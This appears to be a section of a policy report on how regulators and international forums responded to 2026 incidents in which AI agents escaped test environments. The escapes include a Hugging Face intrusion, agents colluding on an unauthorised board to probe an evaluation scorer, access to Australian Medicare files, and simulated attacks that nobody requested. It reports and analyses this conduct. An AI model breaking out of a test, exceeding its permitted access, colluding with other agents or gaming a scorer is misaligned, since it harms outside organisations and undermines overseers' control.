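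OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, examine the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation* describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than steal the answers.

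METR, which has no legal powers, gave the public far more detail than any regulator had. But a company can invite investigators into an incident that is already public without disclosing others. When METR published on 26 August, OpenAI had not yet confirmed its role in the wiki or RubyGems cases. Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks.

Anthropic reviewed its own records of more than 140,000 test runs and found the three break-ins, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Outsiders cannot check the number of break-ins unless Anthropic lets someone repeat the search.

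UK AISI could test whether models tend to behave this way, but had no power to investigate the incidents. On 28 September it published results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the filters against hacking requests switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside the exercise. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

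Two models are too few to establish a trend, and customers do not get the unfiltered version. But escapes usually involve a model in testing, sometimes with its filters off, so the unfiltered result is the relevant one. OpenAI began releasing Astra more than three weeks before the public saw these figures.

### The Commission's questions

Of the safety institutes, the EU and the summits, only the EU could compel answers. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The duties for model providers had already applied for a year, so the Commission could demand information about events in July. It is less certain whether it could fine a company for something that happened before its power to fine began.

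OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports two requests to each company and dates the replies to 24 November.

The European Commission also called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October. The experts discussed incidents of lost control, whether developers can still monitor their models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

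The formal proceedings the Commission was planning in December would take time. A regulation in force since 10 August (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*) lets a company see the Commission's file and reply in writing to preliminary findings. It also sets out how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission chooses outside experts.

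The companies' best defence would probably be that the Act does not cover models still in testing, which is an unsettled question. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, think it does not cover them and see this as a gap to fix. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, rejected their claim in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*, saying the Act applies once a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

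The Commission repeated to Soares the broader reading in its guidelines, under which a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run. On that reading, a developer with a badly secured test environment is already in breach, and the AI Office could act before an agent escaped. If the law instead applies only after an escape reaches the EU market, the AI Office can act only after the damage has occurred.

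Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, centred on placing products on the market. This supports the narrower reading, though Article 55's wording on a model's development counts against it.

Even if the answer were clear, regulators would still need a suitable remedy. Recalling a model does nothing if the company never released it. The Dublin researcher Harshvardhan Pandit pointed out that a provider can also say it has shut the model down and now uses another. He suggested that regulators could require limits on agents' internet access until the company fixes the safety problem, which would suit these incidents better than a recall.

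### Washington and the states

On 30 September an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios reported that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure did not prompt it.

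The FTC relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices because it has no AI statute. It can compel companies to provide documents and testimony, and go to court if they refuse. It could investigate whether a developer told the truth about its safeguards, or whether its tests exposed other organisations to serious harm that they could not avoid. It has no general power to make developers report incidents, though it could require one company to do so in a settlement.

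By September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a coalition of Republican state attorneys general were both looking into Hugging Face, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI разкри нова атака на своя ИИ*, which relays a Politico report. In Congress, members of both parties proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026).

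On 29 September, President Trump signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it.

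An outside auditor might find a badly secured test environment before an agent gets out. The accord is stricter on this point than the Seoul commitments, which let companies exclude outsiders altogether. But it has no legal force, and nobody can make a company act on what the auditor finds. Meta signed the accord after refusing to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which carries legal consequences.

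### What the companies reported under the AI Act

OpenAI filed at least one formal incident report with the Commission in 2026, and failed to file at least one other.

| Incident | How the public first learned of it | What the Commission received |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Press reports in September | No formal report by 18 September |
| German wiki, May to July | Independent researchers | Formal report, date not disclosed |
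| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Private briefing before OpenAI went public |
| Three organisations, disclosed in July | Anthropic | Private briefing before Anthropic went public |

The Act requires reports only of "serious" incidents. Its definition covers harms for which the Code sets reporting deadlines, such as deaths and disrupted infrastructure, but does not list cybersecurity breaches. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concluded that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

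The wiki incident is a harder case. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) found that it did not obviously fit any part of the definition, and according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026), the Code's reporting deadlines do not clearly cover it either. OpenAI reported it anyway, perhaps because the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, or because the researchers' findings had already made it awkward to say nothing.

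The RubyGems incident was treated differently, although it caused more tangible disruption. The Brussels Times, citing the site's operator, reported that RubyGems closed sign-ups for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 harmful files. OpenAI said its agents had only carried out harmless tasks and gathered public information. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

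One company thus reported an incident that may have fallen below the legal threshold and did not report another that seems closer to it. The definition leaves a lot of room for this, and so does the Commission, which has not published its view of either case. According to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, Regnier told reporters that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" but would not say when the wiki report had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* called the timing "the whole question", because the law requires reports without undue delay and the incident began in the spring.

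The Code covers smaller events indirectly. Hennis notes that a signatory can be required to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model after a near miss, a category the Act never mentions. The Code also lists monitoring public forums as one way to watch how a model behaves after release. A developer that monitored forums for its own agents might have noticed thousands of them on a German wiki, though these agents may not have come from a released model.

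### Medicare: 84 days

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

If the files had belonged to a French health insurer, the Code, which OpenAI signed, would have required the company to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. Because the exact day in August matters, the table uses the earliest and latest possible dates.

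| OpenAI learns on | Days undetected | Days from learning to 10 September | Report due | Days late on 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 44 | 40 | 6 August | 35 |
| 31 August | 74 | 10 | 5 September | 5 |

By this measure, the notification was late regardless of when OpenAI found out. The company could argue that reading some files was not a serious cybersecurity breach and, at most, breached rules that protect fundamental rights such as data protection. The limit would then be 15 days, so notification on 10 September would have been on time if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 26 August.

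The Code would have shortened the delay by 5 to 35 days if OpenAI had met the five-day limit. It would not have shortened the 44 to 74 days before OpenAI knew, which make up more than half of the total, so better monitoring by OpenAI would have saved more time than a stricter deadline.

Under Article 55, the report would also have gone to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article does not mention the organisation whose systems the agent entered, so the insurer would have depended on one of these bodies to tell it what had happened. If the files held personal data, the EU's data-protection law would have given the insurer 72 hours from the time it found out to tell its own regulator.

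Australia had no equivalent. The Commission claims authority over escapes that affect the EU's internal market, and Medicare is outside that market. Australia belongs to the Network and helped run the hacking part of its 2025 test of agents. But membership gave Australia no right to be told that an agent had got into its government's files, because the members share testing methods and the Network places no duties on developers.

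### Would coordination have helped?

One reading of the summer is that the system failed because nobody had a duty to coordinate. The Medicare case supports this, as do the separate inquiries by the Commission, the FTC and state attorneys general, which investigated some of the same companies under different laws and confidentiality rules. UK AISI had the most relevant technical experience but no formal role in any of these inquiries. In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI.

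The Network, the obvious place for the institutes to pool what they knew, had no procedure for incidents, and its July guidance on evaluations did not cover agents. Its members mostly responded separately. On 21 September, five of the ten (Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore) joined a wider call for shared ways to report serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The call came from heads of government rather than from the institutes.

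There is some support for the other reading, that overlapping bodies caught what a single one would have missed. A single regulator that relied on companies' reports would have missed the RubyGems incident, which the Commission could question OpenAI about only after outsiders had looked into it. Anthropic found its three cases by searching its records after OpenAI's disclosure. American investigators can also demand documents about incidents that never touched the EU market.

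The people who uncovered these incidents mostly worked outside the official bodies. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, four security researchers traced the wiki edits, and the Wall Street Journal first reported OpenAI's role in the RubyGems case. No safety institute or regulator was the first to make any of these cases public. Overlap among official bodies helped more afterwards, when the Commission could press companies that American law did not require to disclose anything.

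The overlap also depended on evidence that outsiders could see. Anyone could read the German wiki, but only OpenAI or the Australian government could have discovered that an agent had opened files in a private system. In such a case, a second or third regulator adds little unless the developer discloses the incident.

A duty to coordinate would have had the same limit, since authorities cannot share a report they have not received. A more useful first step would be to require developers to tell the affected organisation directly, wherever it is, within a few days of discovering the access. OpenAI moved in this direction on 5 September, when it promised a framework for disclosing such cases. According to Euronews (2026), it admitted that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting them. The framework would be voluntary, so it would apply only to OpenAI and only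 for as long as the company chose to keep it.

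## The United Nations, the G7, China and the United States: forums outside the three parts

After the incidents of summer 2026, governments did much of their talking about AI outside the institutes, the AI Act and the summits. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, and two days later the White House announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Some of these forums are older than the safety institutes, and a few have barely started work. Together they reach far more countries than the Network does, but by December 2026 none had placed a binding duty on a developer.

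| Forum | Who takes part | Task or output | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | Yearly summary of research | None; it cannot prescribe policy |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and researchers | Discussion and a summary | None |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them with a veto | Briefings on AI | A briefing binds nobody; a resolution could bind every UN member |
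| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Hiroshima code for developers | Voluntary |
| Council of Europe convention | Members of the Council and other states | Treaty on AI and human rights | Binds states that ratify it, once it is in force |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | China and 28 other countries | Founding agreement | States aims; no known duties for developers |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Talks and an incident channel | Political promise |
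| San Francisco Declaration | The United States and nine partners | Shared principles and planned working groups | Political declaration |

### The United Nations: a panel, a dialogue and the Security Council

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) traces the UN's current work on AI back to an advisory body of 39 experts that the Secretary-General set up in 2023. The General Assembly passed two resolutions in 2024, one on safe and trustworthy AI and one on helping countries build the capacity to use it. Later that year, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue. In August 2025, General Assembly resolution 79/325 set out how both would work.

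The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Once a year they summarise existing research in a report that can inform policy but may not prescribe it. The General Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China, Russia and America's European allies in favour and the United States and Paraguay against.

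The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments, open to every UN member. The first one opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister preparing the 2027 AI summit, told the meeting that AI governance must put people at the centre, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The co-chairs write a summary of what governments have said, but the participants do not negotiate rules and no government has to accept the summary.

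This makes the Dialogue resemble the New Delhi summit, with two differences. It has a mandate from the General Assembly, so it doesn't depend on a country volunteering to host it. The UN also has permanent staff who can keep its records, and a government could at least ask them what became of an earlier proposal.

The Security Council is the only body in the table that could bind governments that had not agreed, but its meeting on 23 September did not bind any. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the members about the dangers of AI, according to the Associated Press' *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* Any of the five permanent members can block a resolution, and two of them are the United States and China, so a binding resolution on frontier models would first need a deal between Washington and Beijing.

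### The G7 and the OECD: a code and a questionnaire

The G7 published its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit. The code came out of the Hiroshima Process, which Japan had started as that year's chair. The G7 asks developers to take eleven actions, including testing models before release, watching for misuse afterwards, reporting what their models can and cannot do, protecting model weights and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

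The Hiroshima code covers more subjects than the Seoul commitments but is weaker on severe risk. It sets no risk thresholds, and a company that follows it doesn't promise to hold back a model that tests badly.

In February 2025 the OECD began collecting reports on how companies apply the G7 code of conduct. Each company answers the same seven-section questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first analysis covered 20 organisations. The answers are easier to compare than the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul, because each company designs its own framework. But companies take part voluntarily, and no outside auditor checks their answers.

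G7 leaders' interest in the subject has varied with the host, as it has at the AI summits. Canada's G7 summit in 2025 produced a statement on AI and prosperity that dealt mostly with adoption. France hosted the next summit at Evian in June 2026. Neither meeting could have made the Hiroshima code binding, because the G7 has no treaty and no power to legislate. The reporting scheme can continue when a host's priorities change because the OECD runs it with permanent staff, which the AI summits have never had.

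### The Council of Europe: one treaty, waiting for ratifications

The Council of Europe's convention is the only AI-specific treaty among these instruments that imposes duties on how states govern AI. Its parties must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers public authorities directly. For private companies, a state can either apply the convention's obligations or take other suitable measures, which gives governments that dislike regulating business considerable discretion.

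The Council of Europe's AI treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council members. As of March 2026 it had none. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden. Ratification under President Trump looks unlikely, given how he describes international rules on AI.

The convention would do little about frontier models even if it were in force. It excludes activities that protect national security, and it excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. An agent that escapes a test and reads someone's medical files might fall under this exception, so the drafters dealt with a situation like the summer of 2026 more explicitly than the EU did. But the convention has no regulator or fines. Its parties would report to a conference of the parties, and a state could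 ignore criticism there, though with some political damage.

Guey and colleagues give the convention four points out of five for institutional structure, one more than the G7's code. They also describe every instrument on their list except WAICO as operating, which is too generous to the convention, since no state had ratified it three months before. The score measures how complete the convention's design is, and the number of ratifications is a better guide to whether it constrains anyone.

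### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The founding members include China, Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. Asia Times (2026) describes China's 28 partners as mainly from the Global South.

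UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi Jinping had proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology. WAICO is not part of the UN, but his presence gave it some standing with governments that might otherwise have seen it as a purely Chinese project.

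The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Its day-to-day work is less clear. Its Chinese backers mostly talk about access to the technology. At the same conference, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars and proposed cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also called for greater awareness of risks and for keeping AI under human control. China itself made the training offer, so it is not yet evidence of what WAICO can do with its own money.

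#### Where WAICO fits

A month before the signing, Guey and colleagues tried to place WAICO among the existing bodies. They scored how strongly each of their fifteen instruments emphasises certain principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1. They then combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Guey and colleagues' orientation score can range from −2 to +3. The AI Act scores −2, the G7's code and the Council of Europe convention −1.5, the UN's panel and dialogue 0, and WAICO +2. WAICO and the UN bodies get the full score of 1 for membership. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to every state and scores +1 for orientation, but they place it near the centre because it is anchored in human rights. They conclude that only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative, which is a declaration, combine universal membership with a clear lean towards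 sovereignty and development.

The index is flawed for this report's purposes because it treats safety as the opposite of development. An organisation that put full weight on both would score 0 on those two principles together, and so would one that cared about neither. A score of +2 therefore does not mean that WAICO will ignore safety. "Safety and controllability" is one of the principles in the 2025 Chinese action plan that accompanied the proposal. The researchers also relied on their own judgement to assign scores and did not check whether other people would give the same ones.

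They considered the objection that their list leaves out development bodies with wide membership, such as the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and answered that such bodies are technical and don't set general rules for AI. That is reasonable, but it means WAICO's position looks unoccupied partly because of how they defined it. A developing country that wants data centres and training might see WAICO as one more donor in a fairly crowded field.

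Guey and colleagues also made three predictions, which the founding allows a first look at.

| Prediction, June 2026 | Evidence since the signing |
|---|---|
| Members will mostly be developing countries absent from Western-led bodies | Fits so far, on Asia Times' description |
| Members will not have to meet political conditions | Xinhua reports a commitment to the UN Charter and mentions no other condition |
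| Few members will also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly advanced economies | None of the six founders that Xinhua names is a member |

The evidence is thin. Xinhua, which is Chinese state media, named only six founders, and other reports relied on it, including *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026). The first prediction was also easy, since the United States was never likely to join.

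They thought WAICO could become a competitor to the Western clubs, a complement to the UN or a place where developing countries agree on common positions. They favoured the last, and called such a body "a caucus with an address". If they are right, WAICO's lack of power over developers matters less, because its 29 member governments could agree a position in Shanghai and argue for it in the Global Dialogue in New York. In June nobody had settled who would pay for the organisation or how its members would vote, and those decisions will determine whether the other 28 have any influence over China.

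### The American position

Donald Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," using his preferred abbreviation for "super intelligence", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people had to manage very carefully. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* gave equal weight to his praise and his caution.

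Trump didn't explain what makes a regulation "globalist", but his government seems to refuse cooperation where a universal body might acquire authority over American companies. It voted against the UN panel and stayed out of the Paris statement, which endorsed the panel. It seems willing to cooperate where it chooses the partners or gives up no control. It remains in the Network, signed the New Delhi declaration and has started two international arrangements of its own.

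One of those arrangements is Pax Silica, an American-led partnership that seven countries founded in December 2025 to protect the AI supply chain of minerals, chips and factories. Its founding text was non-binding, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence*. On 15 November 2026 the partnership produced the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. The seven founders (Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) signed it with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

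The signatories agreed to protect critical infrastructure, such as ports, power supplies and communications, and sensitive technology. They count technology as sensitive, including software and know-how, if its theft would give an adversary a military or intelligence advantage. The signatories plan five working groups, on pro-innovation policies, AI adoption, supply chains, secure hubs for those supply chains, and security and resilience.

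None of the five is responsible for testing models. The last could take this on, since six of its ten signatories already test together in the Network and so have the staff. But the declaration is about protecting AI from adversaries, whereas the Network began out of concern about what AI might do to people. The two subjects overlap on the theft of model weights, which both the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code of Practice require companies to guard against. If the supply-chain partners wanted a common minimum, they could reuse the Code's security measures.

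*US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the agreement the following week. If the Commission signed, the EU would share a working group on pro-innovation policy with a government that objects to EU digital rules.

The declaration does not name China, but Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, responded that AI is the shared wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed and exclusive blocs around it, according to Sky News Arabia. This is consistent with WAICO's open membership. American export controls have cut China off from the best chips, so the position also serves its interests, and it is hard to separate the two motives.

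### What Washington and Beijing say they agreed

The other American arrangement is with China. The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes this difference to the two sides' aims, with the Americans wanting to manage specific risks and the Chinese seeing the talks as one way to steady the whole relationship.

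More than two years then passed without another official round. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, the Tsinghua University scholar Xiao (2026) found this gap remarkable given the number of incidents. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the talks, which a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. The two leaders met again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

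The two sides describe the results in similar but not identical terms.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
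| Testing before release | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects an exchange of best practices | Not in the September statement |
| Military use | Bessent says the presidents agreed that humans must be involved | Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control |

ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the September wording from both the White House and China's State Council. The two differ slightly in terminology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

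The presidents ended their September talks without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had earlier announced plans for an incident line (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). CBS News reported no major breakthroughs but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

#### The incident channel

Bessent gave more detail in a November speech, saying that each country would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, and that the two expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted the speech. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the Azerbaijani news agency Report, which cites the official text, gives the same account. Bessent also warned that the two countries' interests would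 not always coincide.

The channel could be useful in a case like the attack on Hugging Face. If an American agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take the intrusion for an attack by the American government. A quick message saying that it came from a company's failed experiment could prevent retaliation, if Beijing believed it.

But a government can only pass on what it knows, and American law did not require OpenAI to report its escapes. The channel would not have helped during the weeks when OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki, unless the company had chosen to tell the government. A domestic duty to report incidents would therefore make the channel much more useful. The two governments have also not published a definition of a serious incident, and defining one caused trouble even under the much more detailed EU rules.

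#### Humans and military decisions

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two versions of the promise. One is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and the other is that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

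A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first rule but comply with the second, as long as a person had ordered the operation it belonged to. No written statement after the talks contains either rule, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, both governments put the agreement in writing.

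Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that officers under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is still "involved" in each decision, so no one could identify a breach until "involved" is defined.

China's published position is more general. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi urged both countries to address the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His remarks are compatible with what Bessent described but don't confirm it.

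#### Whether the dialogue can do technical work

Bessent leads the American side, Quartz (2026) reported in July. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, said in May that the two countries' trade negotiators were the main coordinators of the AI agenda. It described this as an advantage because the trade teams meet often and know each other.

The arrangement can also turn safety into something to trade. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Their truce on tariffs runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. His assurance would be more credible if technical staff, whose work doesn't depend on the tariff talks, ran the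 incident channel.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* makes the related criticism that, without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise what follows, leaders' support for a dialogue produces "a channel rather than a process". This applies to the United States, where CAISI can test models but its experts had little say over Mythos and Fable. China's counterpart is a coalition of research bodies rather than a single agency. Before the two governments could compare tests, each would have to decide who could speak for it.

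### The G20 in Miami

As of early December, Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said that Xi planned to attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so it could in principle discuss almost anything missing from the other forums. This is unlikely under the American plan for the meeting, whose themes are removing regulations, affordable energy and "pioneering new technologies", according to TRT World's *Trump announces Miami will host 2026 G20 summit* (2025). Bessent, who drafted the programme, also leads the dialogue with China and could use the meeting to put the military understanding in writing. Trump, Xi and Putin signed a joint statement when they met in Shenzhen, but it dealt with strategic stability, international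 security and energy, according to *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026).

### Duplication and gaps

The clearest duplication is between the UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report. Both bring experts together to summarise research without recommending policy, so it is reasonable to question whether they are both needed.

The work is partly divided, since Bengio's team now leaves the wider subjects to the UN panel. The panel has the authority of a General Assembly vote, while the Safety Report's team has more experience and a secretariat that already works with UK AISI. Having two reports could be a safeguard, since a government that put pressure on one would still have to deal with the other. But their findings on the same question could differ slightly, and governments could quote whichever suits them. Sharing a list of the evidence both have reviewed would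 reduce this risk with little extra work.

Companies also face duplication. A large developer may answer the OECD's questionnaire, publish a framework under the Seoul commitments, send model reports to the AI Office and publish another framework under California's law, with much of the same content in each. The OECD could probably reduce this work the most, because it has a standard form and members on both sides of the Atlantic. But regulators would have to accept its form in place of their own, and none has promised to.

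The UN, WAICO, the New Delhi endorsers and China, through its own training programme, also all promise to help developing countries. Overlap does less harm here, because a country can accept training from several sources.

The most serious gap is that no forum brings the United States, China and the EU together to compare how they test frontier models.

| Forum | United States | China | EU | Works on testing models |
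|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| US-China dialogue | Yes | Yes | No | Expected, according to Bessent |
| UN Global Dialogue | Yes, as a UN member | Yes | Takes part as an observer | No |
| G7 | Yes | No | Yes | Only through companies' own reports |
| WAICO | No | Yes | No | No sign so far |
| San Francisco Declaration | Yes | No | Expected to sign | No |
| G20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

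The gap would matter in an ordinary incident. Agents from Moonshot, a Chinese developer, have got out of a test environment, as have agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. If such an agent entered a French hospital's records, Chinese officials would have a channel for telling Washington but no similar one for Paris or Brussels. The AI Office could question Moonshot if its model was on the EU market, but it would have no agreed method for comparing its tests with those Chinese researchers had already run.

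The bilateral approach has advantages, because two governments agree more easily than three and the United States and China host nearly all the frontier developers. If the two reached a real agreement on testing before release, it would cover the models that pose most of the risk. But Australia's experience with Medicare suggests that it would leave out countries harmed by agents built elsewhere. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has promised to warn other countries.

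Zeng and colleagues would fill such gaps through a framework centred on the UN. They argue that national rules can't contain risks that cross borders and that differences between countries are fragmenting governance. They wrote for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, and Beijing also prefers a UN-centred system, but the project had a co-leader at Cambridge and the argument doesn't depend on who sponsored it. The proposal's practical weakness is that the UN would need the cooperation of the United States, which has the most frontier developers and voted against even a panel that cannot make recommendations.

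A smaller step would need no new institution. Because the Network's first guide on evaluations is public, American and Chinese officials could use it as a starting point for exchanging testing practices, and Chinese researchers could send comments to the members who wrote it. This would keep sensitive work on weapons and hacking out of the exchange. It would also give the EU, as a member of the Network, an indirect part in a conversation that now takes place without it.

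## The autumn 2026 declarations: an attempt to join the parts

In autumn 2026 two groups of governments tried to pull this scattered work together. Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, and seven weeks later France hosted the signing of the Paris Call. Both groups were reacting to that summer's break-ins by AI agents. Only political leaders signed the Call for Control, which makes substantial demands. Political leaders and companies both signed the Paris Call, which is worded more cautiously.

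### The Call for Control

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched their text as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. It contains three demands.

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
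2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

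The leaders use the word "mandatory" in a demand addressed to companies, which can only bind themselves, although the Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the leaders as urging binding measures. A developer that wrote a compulsory test into its own protocol would arguably have met this demand. Only governments could make the test a legal duty, and the second demand, which is addressed to them, does not include this.

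The third demand is the most ambitious and the least specific. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders neither defined the thresholds nor created an agency. An institution that convenes states when a model crosses a threshold would first need agreed thresholds. Governments still have not agreed on any, although ministers promised in Seoul to develop them. The signatories also name none of the "existing international mechanisms" they want to build on.

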